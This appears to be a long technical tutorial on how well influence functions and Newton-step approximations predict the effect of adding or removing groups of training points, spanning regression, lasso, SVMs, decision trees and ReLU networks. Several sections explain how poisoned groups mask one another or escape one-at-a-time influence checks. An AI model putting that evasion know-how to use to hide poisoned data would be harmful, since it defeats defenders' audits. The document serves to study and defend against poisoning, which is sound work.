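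With a squared loss, the influence estimate overstates the effect of adding points, because their pull weakens as the fit approaches them. For the median, it understates the effect. Poison far above the median keeps pulling with constant force and adds no curvature, so the Newton step equals the influence estimate, and both fall short of the maxbias curve. The error reverses when the poison is removed. With 40% poison, the median of standard normal data sits at 0.967, so removing the poison shifts it by 0.967 back to 0. The influence estimate of that shift is 1.33, which is 38% too large.

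In logistic regression, a point's contribution to the Hessian is weighted by ŷ(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 when ŷ is one half and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure, whether or not it is right. An easy example with a flipped label therefore has nearly the largest gradient possible for its features but adds almost no curvature. For such a point, the influence estimate and the Newton step are nearly equal, and neither accounts for how the curvature from all the other points changes as the fit moves.

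### Why each poisoned copy looks harmless

A defender who examines training points one at a time can miss a group of poisoned points, because their individual effects can add up to much less than the effect of removing them together. Suppose a least-squares model predicts 0 at some unusual input, and an attacker adds m copies of that input with the label 1. If the input's leverage in the clean data is 1 (a point outside the data can have any positive leverage), the prediction there moves to m/(1 + m), which is 0.909 with ten copies and 0.900 with nine. Deleting all ten copies returns the prediction to 0, but deleting any one changes it by only 0.009, or 1% of the shift the attacker caused. A defender who retrained the model without each point in turn would conclude that all ten were harmless.

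The influence scores have the same problem because they are computed from the poisoned fit. The ten copies have pulled the model to within 0.09 of their label, so their residuals, and hence their gradients, are small. Their scores add up to a predicted change of 0.083, one eleventh of the true change. The same masking hid the four-million-dollar income from the outlier check. An attacker can cause it with points that pull the model in nearly the same direction, even if they aren't exact duplicates.

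### What happened on real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, ran the first large test. They trained regularised logistic regression on five data sets of 1,800 to 55,000 training points, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. For each data set they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group.

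They tried to make the approximation fail. Removing a random group barely changes a model, so most of their groups consisted of points that shared a feature value, clustered together in their inputs or gradients, or all had high influence on the same test example. They measured the change in the prediction on a test point, in the loss on that point, and in the total loss on the removed points.

The influence estimates ranked the groups well, with a Spearman rank correlation (which equals 1 when two orderings agree completely) between 0.89 and 0.99. But their sizes were often badly off, and nearly always too small. The Newton step was much closer to the retraining effect on the data sets where it was computed, though less so for the hospital data. So most of the error came from using the wrong Hessian rather than from the higher derivatives of the loss.

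Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. In a language data set written by several hundred crowdworkers, Koh and colleagues treated each worker's examples as a group. Rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres.

They then showed that influence estimates need not rank groups well in general. The Newton step's parameter change is the influence estimate's change multiplied by the matrix (I − H⁻¹H_S)⁻¹, which can stretch the change by different amounts for different groups. For example, suppose the estimates for groups A and B are 1 and 3. If A consists of 40 copies with leverage 0.02 and B of 40 scattered points, the true effects are about 5 and 3, and the order flips. Their counterexample was a data set with repeated points on two perpendicular axes. Removing copies on one axis stretched the change far more than removing copies on the other, so a small estimate did not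 imply a small effect.

The matrix can also rotate the parameter change, so the influence estimate for a test point may be zero even though the true change affects that point. Koh and colleagues drew 120 points in 60 dimensions, picked the pairs whose removal rotated the change most, and solved for a test point that exposed the problem. For some pairs, the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. Such cases take deliberate construction, which a poisoner can do. The groups in the large test all came from ordinary training data, in which no one had arranged for a few points to control a direction of their own.

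With a penalty of strength λ on the squared parameters, the stretch for copies of one point is at most a factor of 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the unregularised Hessian. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, λ was tiny compared with σ, so the bound allowed very large factors. They left open why the influence estimates were far more accurate than the bound guaranteed.

They also suggested that if influence estimates overstate the effect of adding points, a sum of influence scores might serve as a cautious measure of how vulnerable a data set and model are to poisoning. This works with a squared loss and copies of one point, since the true effect is always smaller than the estimate. It doesn't carry over to losses that saturate, and for a mixed group the rotation can make the estimate too small or give it the wrong sign.

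### When the quantity of interest is itself curved

In their tests, influence estimates understated the effect of removing a group, except when the removal lowered the loss on a test point. In that case, they tended to overstate the improvement. This error comes from the curvature of the test loss, not from the Hessian of the training loss. The influence estimate replaces the test loss, a convex function of the parameters, with its tangent. A convex function lies above its tangent, so the estimate understates increases in loss and overstates decreases.

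Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the missing term, ½δᵀH_fδ, where δ is the estimated parameter change and H_f is the Hessian of the quantity of interest. This correction is a sum over pairs of points in the group. In logistic regression, two similar inputs with the same label get a positive term, which reduces the benefit of adding both, because the second mostly repeats the first. Two similar inputs with different labels get a negative term, because together they help to place the boundary. Across six combinations of data set and model, including logistic regression, the corrected estimate ranked groups substantially better than the plain sum. However, the correction still uses the influence estimate of δ, so if that estimate is five times too small, as for the 40 copies, the correction is 25 times too small.

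For untargeted poisoning, this curvature accounts for the whole effect. Hu and colleagues point out that influence scores are all zero when the quantity of interest is the training loss, because its gradient vanishes at the fitted parameters. The same holds for the expected loss on clean data at the clean minimum. To first order, then, a small amount of any poison does not harm average clean performance. The damage grows with the square of the parameter shift. On a finite test set the gradient isn't exactly zero, so the scores aren't either, but they mostly measure chance differences between the test set and the training set. Influence scores are much better suited to targeted attacks, where the loss on the attacker's chosen input usually has a large gradient.

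### Error rates in n, d and k

Until recently, proofs that a Newton step is accurate assumed that the loss curves upward by some minimum amount at every parameter value. Logistic loss doesn't, since it flattens out as the parameters grow. A regularisation penalty of strength λ supplies the minimum curvature, but the error bound then contains 1/λ³, which is large for the small penalties that people use.

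Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, assume conditions only near the Newton step. The loss on the remaining data must curve upward around the point where the step lands, and its Hessian must not change much along the step. The loss then has a minimum close to that point, and if the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model.

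They applied this to logistic regression with n training points, d independent standard normal features and k removed points. The table shows how the parameter errors scale, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Average over random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step: distance from the retrained model | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Influence estimate: distance from the Newton step | (k^(3/2)·d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2))/n² | (k² + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2))/n² |

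The upper and lower bounds match, so the errors are of this size. Removing a random group moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Relative to this shift, the error is about √(kd)/n for the Newton step and (k + d)/n for the influence estimate. These relative errors are of the same order when k equals d, but the Newton step is much more accurate when one of k and d is much larger than the other.

With n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 25, the parameters shift by about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The influence estimate has an error of about 0.0125% of that shift, and the Newton step about 0.005%. If one chooses λ to do well on test data, the older bound scales as k²n/d², which is 62,500 here, far larger than the shift itself. That bound also gets worse as the data set grows.

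The theorem assumes that k and d are both far below √n. With a million points √n is 1,000, so removing 25 points easily satisfies the assumption, but a 3% attack on the spam filter, which involves 30,000 messages, does not. The assumption also keeps (k + d)/n far below 2/√n, which is 0.2% for a million points. The theorem therefore shows which approximation is better only where either would be good enough for nearly any purpose. Any fixed contamination fraction eventually falls outside this range as n grows.

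Rubinstein and Hopkins say the restriction simplifies the proofs, and they expect no sudden change beyond it. They conjecture that the averages for random groups hold even when k and d are a constant fraction of n. For the worst group, they conjecture an extra Newton error of k²·d^(3/2)/n³, which comes from remaining points that happen to lie along the direction of the shift.

Even so, an attacker who writes new points can construct a worse group than theirs by concentrating the points where the clean data are thin. Their worst group is chosen from a sample of normal data, in which a small group of k points can supply only a share of order (k + d)/n of the curvature in any direction, whereas the 40 copies supplied 80%.

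### Rescaled influence functions

Correcting each point's influence estimate for its own leverage before summing over the group improves the approximation with little extra compute. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, do this by computing the Newton step for removing each point alone and adding these steps. In logistic regression, this means dividing each point's influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ)·xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. The method keeps the scores additive and needs no inverse beyond H⁻¹, and in their experiments it took hardly any longer than the ordinary influence estimate.

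The rescaling matters most when there are many parameters per data point. A set of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features has an average leverage of at most 0.013, so the rescaling changes little. With 1,000 of those reviews, the average could be as high as 0.51, which would double the typical score. In tests on images, email and sound recordings, with 0.1% to 5% of the training set removed each time, the rescaled estimates mostly agreed with the Newton step and with retraining, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small.

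This also partly answers the open question about ranking. If most points in a data set have similar leverage, the influence estimates are all too small by about the same factor, so their order is right, but it can be wrong when leverages differ. Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a case in classifying cats and dogs, where the factor varied so much between groups chosen in different ways that a larger influence estimate didn't reliably mean a larger effect. The rescaled estimates still ranked those groups correctly.

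They also ran a small poisoning test. They took a test image, such as an automobile, added it to the training set with the label "truck", trained the classifier, and estimated how much removing that image would change the prediction on it. The rescaled estimate was close to the actual change, while the ordinary one was too low. But they poisoned only one point at a time, which is the case that a correction for individual leverage can handle.

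For the 40 copies with leverage 0.02, the method rescales by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, while the correct factor is 5. Its guarantee assumes that the curvatures of different points hardly overlap. Identical points overlap as much as possible, and at a leverage of 0.02 the guarantee covers at most 24 copies. Rubinstein and Hopkins say they don't expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

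Two further corrections account for the group as a whole. Removing a random fraction k/n of the data shrinks the whole Hessian by about that fraction, so their 2026 paper multiplies the rescaled sum by n/(n − k). This raises the estimate by about 3% when 3% of the data is removed, and by a third when 25% is removed. With this second factor, the estimate was about as accurate as the Newton step on random removals from synthetic data and film reviews. The factor helps little for a coherent group, because the loss of curvature isn't spread evenly.

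The other option is to compute a joint step for the whole group. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) does this for rankings built from pairwise comparisons between players, where dropping a player deletes all of that player's comparisons at once. It takes the summed influence step first, then one Newton step on the remaining comparisons, and uses the leverage correction only for single comparisons. Computing a Newton step for each group is practical when there are only as many groups as players.

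A group's summed influence may be near zero because its members have little effect or because their large effects cancel, and the sum doesn't show which. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) clusters the members by the parameter change that each one implies, then uses the group's own curvature to weight each cluster's contribution. The resulting estimates explain more of the variation in loss than the plain sum does. However, the experiments compare them with a substitute objective that penalises departures from the original model, so they don't show how close the estimates come to actual retraining.

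### Searching for the most influential group

So far the group of data was given, but a defender often has to find it, as does anyone who wants to know whether a few data points are responsible for a conclusion. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of small loans in which dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households changed the estimated effect to a significant one of the opposite sign. Checking every set of 16 households would take over 10⁴⁶ years at one second per set.

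The usual shortcut computes every point's influence score once and drops the k points with the highest scores. It requires only one model fit, but it fails even in simple least squares.

Ranking points by influence score can miss a single outlier. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which changes the fitted slope to nearly +1. The added point's leverage h is about 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the fitted line passes almost exactly through it and its residual is about 0.002, while ordinary points have residuals of around 2. The influence score is the product of the residual and a leverage-like term, and it is lower here for the outlier than for some ordinary point, so the method drops the ordinary point instead. Dividing the score by 1 − h fixes the error in this case.

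The repair isn't enough when there are several outliers. In the next example from Huang and colleagues, ten of 1,010 points sit in a clump far to the right of the others. The slope is 0.52 with the clump and −0.99 without it. Choosing the worst ten points to drop by influence scores, or even by exact leave-one-out effects, gives a mixture of clump and ordinary points, and the slope stays positive after refitting without them. The clump members mask one another, while ordinary points look influential because the clump has tilted the line away from them, an error statisticians call swamping. Huang and colleagues also prove that, as two points move to infinity together, the sum of their individual effects tends to zero regardless of the effect of removing both.

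Hu and colleagues describe the opposite failure. Removing either of two points alone can have a large effect in the desired direction, yet removing both can have less effect than removing just one. Removing the first point shifts the fit, and the second may then pull the new fit in the desired direction, so removing it as well undoes part of the effect.

A better procedure is greedy removal, which removes the most influential point, refits the model, rescores the remaining points, and repeats. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair in the cancellation case, provided the most influential single point belongs to that pair. In their experiments on a regression task, a logistic classifier and a small neural network, it found more influential groups than one-pass selection at every group size they tried. Huang and colleagues tested removals of at most 1% of the data, and greedy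 removal using exact single-point effects was the only method that never failed. It needs about as many refits as there are points to drop, which takes little compute for least squares but a lot for a large model.

Refitting doesn't completely solve masking, because the procedure still chooses its first point by evaluating points one at a time. Suppose there are two pairs of duplicates that don't interact. Each point in pair A has an influence estimate of 1 and a leverage of 0.45, and each point in pair B has an estimate of 3 and negligible leverage. Removing one A point has an effect of 1.8 and removing one B point has an effect of 3, so the procedure removes a B point. After refitting, the comparison is the same, so it removes the other B point, for a total effect of 6. Removing both A points would have had an effect of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

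Huang and colleagues found adversarial data sets on which greedy removal with exact effects failed, but no realistic ones without an adversary. A poisoned training set is adversarial by definition, so the search may fail on it. If dropping the selected points and retraining reverses the result, the result is fragile, however crude the scores used to select the points. If the result doesn't change, a more damaging group may still be in the data.

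## Non-smooth estimators and models

In least squares and logistic regression, the errors for large groups came mostly from curvature that the altered data add or remove. That explanation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and that the estimate changes continuously with the data. The median, the lasso, support vector machines, decision trees and most neural networks violate at least one of these assumptions. Sometimes an influence function still exists, but the formula −H⁻¹∇ℓ doesn't compute it. In other cases the formula gives the correct derivative at zero contamination, but that derivative doesn't predict the effect of 10% poison.

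### A kink in the loss

The sample median minimises Σ|xᵢ − t|, which is linear between data points. Its second derivative is zero between the data points and undefined at them, so −H⁻¹∇ℓ requires division by zero. The median's influence function, ±1/(2f(t₀)), where f is the population density and t₀ the population median, is instead derived from the average score over the population, whose slope, −2f(t), is nonzero wherever f is positive.

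Computing the influence from data therefore requires estimating the density f at the median. A common way is to replace the absolute value with Huber's loss with a small threshold b, which gives an influence of b divided by the share of the data within b of the estimate. For Rousseeuw's nine ordinary incomes, the result is 0.18 at b = 0.02, 0.11 at b = 0.05 and 0.30 at b = 0.2. The choice of b matters less with a million points, because even a narrow band then contains thousands of them. The exact derivative of the sample median with respect to the weight of one of the nine incomes is zero, because slightly increasing that weight doesn't move the median.

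Even when the density is known exactly, the predicted effect of a single point is unreliable. Víšek (1996), in *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates*, studied how deleting one observation changes a regression. If the score ψ is continuous, the change has an upper bound proportional to the gross-error sensitivity. With the median's score, which is discontinuous, the change can be much larger than that sensitivity suggests.

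Deleting one point above the median of an odd number of values lowers the median by half the gap to the next value down. In a large sample, that gap has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(nf), where f is the density at the median, so the average shift equals the influence estimate, 1/(2nf). But in about 5% of samples the shift is more than three times the estimate, and a larger n doesn't change that percentage. Deleting 200 points from above the median moves it across 100 gaps, and their total varies by only about 10%. For the median, the first-order prediction therefore improves as the group grows, until the group is such a large share of the data that the curvature of the maxbias curve matters.

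Repeated values make the problem worse because they mask one another. If 40% of the data equal 0.1, just above the clean centre, the median is 0.1, and deleting a few of those copies doesn't change it.

### The lasso and changes in its active set

The lasso is least squares with a penalty of λ times the absolute value of each coefficient. The penalty's kink at zero sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The nonzero coefficients form the active set.

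With a single parameter, the lasso reduces to soft-thresholding. Minimising ½E[(X − t)²] + λ|t| gives

t = sign(m)·max(|m| − λ, 0),

where m is the mean. Suppose the clean mean is 0, λ is 0.5 and an attacker places poison at 5. The contaminated mean is 5ε, so the estimate stays at zero until ε reaches 0.1. After that it rises by 0.05 for every further percentage point of poison, reaching 0.5 at ε = 0.2 and 1.0 at ε = 0.3. The influence function is zero, which is the correct derivative and exactly right up to 10% contamination. Beyond 10%, a longer Taylor series would not help, because every higher derivative at ε = 0 is also zero.

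The attacker chooses where the flat stretch ends, because poison at x takes effect once ε exceeds λ/x. This threshold is 10% for x = 5, 1% for x = 50 and 0.01% for x = 5,000. For any ε above zero, an attacker can therefore move the estimate as far as they like by placing the poison far enough away. The influence function is zero at every x, so γ* and the bound εγ* are both zero, while the maxbias is infinite.

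Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, derive the same pattern for regression. Coefficients that the lasso has set to zero have zero influence, and those in the active set follow the least-squares formula, computed on the active variables alone. The influence of the active coefficients is unbounded, and the lasso's breakdown point is 1/n. When they added a single point to a finite sample, the effect on a zero coefficient was almost flat, with small departures from zero at the most extreme points. In their plots, λ is 0.1 and the inputs and responses run from −10 to 10. A point at (10, 10) activates the coefficient once it makes up more than a thousandth of the data.

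Öllerer and colleagues also examine sparse least trimmed squares, which has the same kind of penalty as the lasso but fits only the observations with the smallest residuals. It has a high breakdown point, yet when the true coefficient is zero, its influence function is zero everywhere, as the lasso's is. Their derivations keep λ fixed. In practice analysts choose λ from the data, often by cross-validation, so poisoned data can change the penalty too.

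The kink also causes errors when an approximation starts from the poisoned fit and removes the poison. At ε = 0.2 the soft-thresholded estimate is 0.5, and removing the poison returns it to 0. The influence estimate predicts −0.3 and the Newton step −0.5. The Newton step is more accurate for smooth losses, but it is less accurate here because it exactly solves a problem in which the penalty keeps pushing the estimate down past zero. A Newton step that approximates only the loss as quadratic and keeps the penalty's kink gives the correct value of 0.

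In a lasso with many parameters, an analyst can check whether a predicted change would cross a kink. A coefficient stays at zero while its input's average product with the residuals lies between −λ and λ, so the analyst computes to first order how far the poison would move each average and compares that with the distance left to ±λ. In the one-parameter example, the distance is 0.5 and the poison moves the average by 5ε, so the predicted crossing is at ε = 0.1. If no average crosses ±λ and no active coefficient reaches zero, the lasso behaves like ordinary least squares on the active variables, and only the leverage errors of smooth models remain.

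### Influence as a limit of smooth problems

Because the lasso penalty is not differentiable at zero, it is also awkward to define an influence function for the lasso in general. Avella-Medina (2017), in *Influence functions for penalized M-estimators*, replaces the penalty with a sequence of smooth penalties that converge to it, computes the influence function for each, and takes the limit. The paper shows that the limit is the same whichever sequence is used. Later work on robust sparse regression uses the same construction, including *The Adaptive τ-Lasso* (2023) and *Ultrahigh-dimensional Robust and Efficient Sparse Regression using Non-Concave Penalized Density Power Divergence* (2018).

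Öllerer and colleagues take the limit using the smooth penalty t·tanh(Kt), which approaches |t| as K grows. In the soft-threshold example, the curvature of this penalty at zero is 2K, so the influence of poison at 5 is 5/(1 + 2Kλ), or 5/(1 + K). This tends to zero as K grows, which agrees with the direct calculation.

| Penalty | Predicted estimate at ε = 0.2 | Actual estimate at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
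| Smooth, K = 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Smooth, K = 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Kinked, the limit | 0 | 0.50 |

Smoothing makes the derivative exist at every step, but it doesn't make the linear approximation more accurate at 20% contamination. The smooth problems have the same bend as the kinked one, over a range that narrows as the smoothing is reduced. The limit is therefore a sound way to define the influence function, but it doesn't show how much contamination the linear approximation can handle before it becomes inaccurate.

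### Support vector machines

A support vector machine for classification assigns each example the loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the model's output and y is 1 or −1, and adds a penalty on the size of f. Examples with y·f(x) above 1 have zero loss and zero gradient. If the penalty's weight stays the same, deleting any number of them does not change the fit, so their influence estimates of zero are exact even for large groups.

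The hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink, where y·f(x) = 1. Examples at the kink limit how far the decision boundary moves when the training data change, but software that sets the missing second derivative to zero leaves only the penalty in the Hessian. Koh and Liang found that influence estimates computed this way for a linear support vector machine were too large. When they used a smooth approximation to the loss for the influence calculation, without changing the trained model, the estimates were close to the effects of retraining.

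Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, study regression models that minimise an average convex loss plus λ‖f‖², where f comes from a space of functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. For losses with two continuous derivatives, they prove that the influence function exists and has the usual form, with the Hessian of the penalised loss. With a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, the influence function is bounded in the response exactly when the slope of the loss is bounded. Their proof doesn't cover Huber's loss or the support vector regression loss, which ignores residuals smaller than a set tolerance.

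For those losses they bound the change itself. If the slope of the loss never exceeds L and the kernel is Gaussian, contaminating a fraction ε of the data moves f by at most 2Lε/λ, whatever the poison. Their illustration has 101 points, L = 1 and λ = 0.05, so moving any one point changes each prediction by at most 0.40, even if the point's new response is 100. At 10% contamination the bound is 4, which is weak protection when the responses run from about −5 to 5. With λ = 0.00005, which they use for another curve, the bound is useless even for a single point. But unlike εγ*, 2Lε/λ is guaranteed to bound the change at every ε, even if the loss has kinks.

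*Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* (Christmann and Van Messem, 2008) extends the influence function to kinked losses by using a derivative that may have different slopes in different directions. If the clean mean in the soft-threshold example is exactly 0.5, for instance, poison above the mean moves the estimate and poison below it does not. Such influences are not additive. One bad value at 5 and another at −4 together leave the mean at 0.5 and the estimate at zero, although the sum of their separate influences is positive.

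Their formula still takes its curvature from the second derivative of the loss, which is zero for a piecewise linear loss, so only the penalty's 2λ remains. This is correct only if hardly any responses fall near the kink. For the median of standard normal data with a penalty of 0.05t², the true influence of a point above the median is 1/(2f + 2λ) = 1.11, where f is the density at the kink. The density contributes 0.80 to the curvature and the penalty only 0.10, so leaving out the density gives an influence of 10, about nine times the true value.

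### Estimators with no linear term

The minimum volume ellipsoid estimate is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains a fixed share of the data. In one dimension, with a share of one half, it is the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds half the values. Its maxbias curve has no finite slope at zero, as Croux and Haesbroeck note. Solving their equation for the curve at the standard normal distribution gives:

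| Contamination fraction ε | Shortest half, worst shift | Median, worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.066 |

Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.01% cuts the median's worst shift a hundredfold but that of the shortest half only tenfold. For small ε, the shortest half's worst shift is about 2.16√ε. The square root appears because sliding an interval of fixed length a distance b away from the centre loses clean data in proportion to b², and poison of mass ε just inside the far edge can offset that loss when b² is proportional to ε. Because the amount of clean data covered depends so weakly on the interval's position, the estimate also converges more slowly than the median on clean data.

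The influence function exists here and is zero everywhere except at ±0.6745, the ends of the clean interval. Poison at 0.90 has no effect until it makes up about 1% of the data, when the best interval switches and the estimate jumps by 0.22. The most damaging position moves closer to 0.6745 as ε shrinks, so a calculation that holds the poison's position fixed while ε goes to zero cannot find it. No bound of the form "constant times ε" holds, because the worst-case shift is of order √ε, which exceeds any such bound when ε is small enough.

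### Decision trees

A decision tree splits the data on one input variable at a time and predicts the average label in each final group, or leaf. A small change in the data can change which split is chosen. If each chosen split is clearly better than the alternatives and the variables take only a few values, a tiny amount of poison changes only the leaf averages, so an influence function exists and is easy to compute. For a continuous variable, the best cut point also shifts as the data change.

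Leaf-based influence methods hold the trained model's splits fixed and calculate how the leaf values would change. This takes little compute, and for a single tree with fixed splits one can recompute the leaf averages exactly for a group of training points of any size. Errors come from splits that retraining would have changed.

A tree with a single split is enough to show how large those errors can be. Take 1,000 examples with two yes-or-no variables, A and B, and 250 examples in each combination. The share of positive labels is as follows:

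| | B = no | B = yes |
|---|---|---|
| **A = no** | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| **A = yes** | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Splitting on A gives groups with average labels of 0.29 and 0.71, and splitting on B gives 0.30 and 0.70. The tree therefore splits on A and predicts 0.71 for an input with A = yes and B = no. An attacker then adds positive examples with A = no and B = yes, which narrow the gap between the averages for A and widen it for B. The tree still splits on A after ten additions, but after eleven, or 1.1% of the data, it splits on B, and its prediction for the same input falls to 0.30.

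The poisoned examples never share a leaf with that input, before or after the switch. A leaf-based method therefore gives them an influence of exactly zero on this prediction in both the clean and poisoned trees, although they caused a drop of 0.41. Averaging many trees, each trained on a random part of the data, makes the change more gradual because the trees switch at different levels of contamination, but a method that holds every tree's splits fixed would still miss it. As with the median, averaging produces a smooth response with a slope that none of the separate pieces has.

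### ReLU networks

In many neural networks, most units apply the function max(0, s), called ReLU, to a weighted sum s of their inputs. A unit is active on an example when s is positive. Because ReLU has a kink at s = 0, the network is not differentiable at parameter values where s is exactly zero for some unit on some example.

In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) smooth the kink in ReLU by replacing it with the softplus function (1/m)·log(1 + e^(ms)), which never differs from ReLU by more than 0.7/m. Each softplus network has second derivatives, so the usual formula gives its influence function. If the parameters stay in a closed, bounded region and the softplus networks converge uniformly to the ReLU network there, the minimisers of the smoothed losses converge to the minimiser of the original loss. Ghosh and Jana then define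 the ReLU network's influence function as the limit of the softplus networks' influence functions. The limit has the same form, with a slope of 0 for an inactive unit, 1 for an active one, and any value between 0 and 1 at the kink. They develop the argument for a training loss meant to resist outliers, but it also covers ordinary least squares.

This shows that the derivative at zero contamination can be meaningful even when the activation function is kinked. It also lets Ghosh and Jana extend their boundedness results to kinked activations. With Gaussian errors, a bad response has unbounded influence under least squares and bounded influence under their loss, whether or not the units are smooth. Their theorem covers the best-fitting parameters, but not whether training finds them among several minima.

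The theorem does not establish that the linear approximation stays accurate once retraining changes which units are active, because it takes ε to zero separately for each m and only then lets m grow. At a fixed ε of 3%, when m is large, the whole bend of the softplus function fits within the distance a unit's input moves, as happened for the lasso when K was large.

A network with one unit and one parameter illustrates the gap. Let f(x) = max(0, x − c), trained to minimise half the squared error, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and clean labels generated with c = 0.5. The attacker adds examples at x = 0.6 with the label −1. The unit is active at 0.6, so the poison pushes c upward, and the influence function for c at the poisoned point is 2.2.

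| Contamination fraction ε | Influence line, shift in c | Actual shift in c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 0.03 | 0.066 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The linear approximation slightly underestimates the shift up to 3% contamination. At 3.8%, c reaches 0.6 and the unit switches off on the poisoned examples, so they can't push c any further and the fit stays exactly at the kink. The approximation is still too low at that point, matches the actual shift at about 4.5%, and increasingly overestimates it after that.

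Influence estimates computed from that poisoned fit depend on the slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero, where 0 and 1 are both allowed. At 20% contamination, removing the poison lowers c by 0.1. With a slope of 0, a common choice, the poisoned examples have zero gradient and the predicted change is zero. With a slope of 1, the predicted fall is 0.38.

The Hessian also has an error, even for clean examples. At c = 0.6 the second derivative of the clean loss is 0.3, but automatic differentiation gives 0.4. Automatic differentiation treats the set of active units as fixed, so it omits the effect of clean inputs just above 0.6, on which the unit would switch off if c rose slightly. The omitted term is the counterpart of the density in the median's influence function. It is proportional to the fitting error at the kink, so it is small in a network that fits its data closely and can be large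 where the poison has pulled the network away from the clean labels.

In a large network, some units are always close to switching between active and inactive on some examples, so even a small parameter change will flip a few of them. The number of flips therefore matters more than whether any occur. An analyst can estimate this number without retraining by applying the predicted parameter change, running the training data through the altered network, and counting the unit–example pairs that switch. If almost none switch, the network is effectively smooth along that step, and the remaining errors are those that smooth models also have. If many switch, the influence estimate describes a network with a different set of active units from the one that retraining would produce.

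## What influence estimates measure in neural networks

The one-unit network had a kink, but training still took it to a single minimum. Training a large network rarely reaches a minimum, and many different minima may be reachable. The formula −H⁻¹∇ℓ then has no clear meaning, so software that scores training examples computes a substitute. Whether the substitute helps predict the result of retraining depends on which substitute is used and how much of the data changes.

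### Four assumptions that fail

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways. Wang, Wang and Ban illustrate this in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* with a two-weight network that predicts w₁w₂x. It fits the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) perfectly whenever w₁w₂ = 2, so its minima form a curve. When they shift the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6, the curve becomes w₁w₂ = 2.5. Gradient descent that continues from the old solution (1, 2) ends near (1.19, 2.10). A fresh run that starts from two equal positive weights ends at (1.58, 1.58), but it would have ended at (1.41, 1.41) on the original data. Comparing (1, 2) with (1.58, 1.58) therefore mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the starting point. All the minima in this example make the same predictions, but in a large network, minima that agree on the training data can make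 different predictions on a test input.

In the same example, the Hessian at (1, 2) has no inverse, because the summed loss has curvature 25 across the curve of minima and zero along it. In larger networks some directions also have negative curvature, because training stopped at a point that is not a minimum. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of the predicted change in that direction.

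Engineers often stop training early, to save compute or avoid overfitting, and the influence formula can then misestimate the effect of retraining without an example. Suppose a model has one parameter t, the data are 100 numbers with average 1, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from t. Gradient descent starts at t = 0 and stops at 0.5. One of the numbers is 3. Retraining from 0 for the same number of small steps, with the weight of the 3 set to zero, changes the final t by −0.0135. The influence formula, applied at 0.5, gives −0.025, almost twice as large a change. Continuing from 0.5 without the 3 until the loss is lowest changes t by +0.48, nearly all of it from the extra training.

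The result also depends on chance, through the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the starting value of t varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, the final value would vary by 0.05, nearly four times the effect of removing the 3. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any prediction into the distance between the prediction and the average outcome over many runs, which a better method can reduce, and the variation among the runs, which no method can predict from the data.

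### Damped inverse Hessians and EK-FAC

The oldest fix adds a small constant λ, called the damping, to every curvature, so in a direction with curvature s the estimate multiplies the gradient by 1/(s + λ) instead of 1/s. With λ = 0.001, this factor hardly changes for a curvature of 1 and halves for a curvature of 0.001. In a flat direction it is 1,000, where the original formula would divide by zero. Damping acts much like a limit on training time. In a flat direction, gradient descent moves by the gradient times the learning rate times the number of steps, so λ = 0.001 corresponds roughly to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

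Damping alone doesn't remove large negative curvatures. Most current software therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is the average over training examples of

Jᵀ H_y J,

where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and H_y is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. For losses that are convex in the outputs, such as squared error and cross-entropy, G has no negative curvature. It omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the bending of the network's outputs. Like the term missing at a ReLU kink, that part matters mainly where the network fits its data badly.

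G is still far too big to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the inversion feasible in three steps, which Heo and colleagues lay out:

- It ignores curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block per layer.
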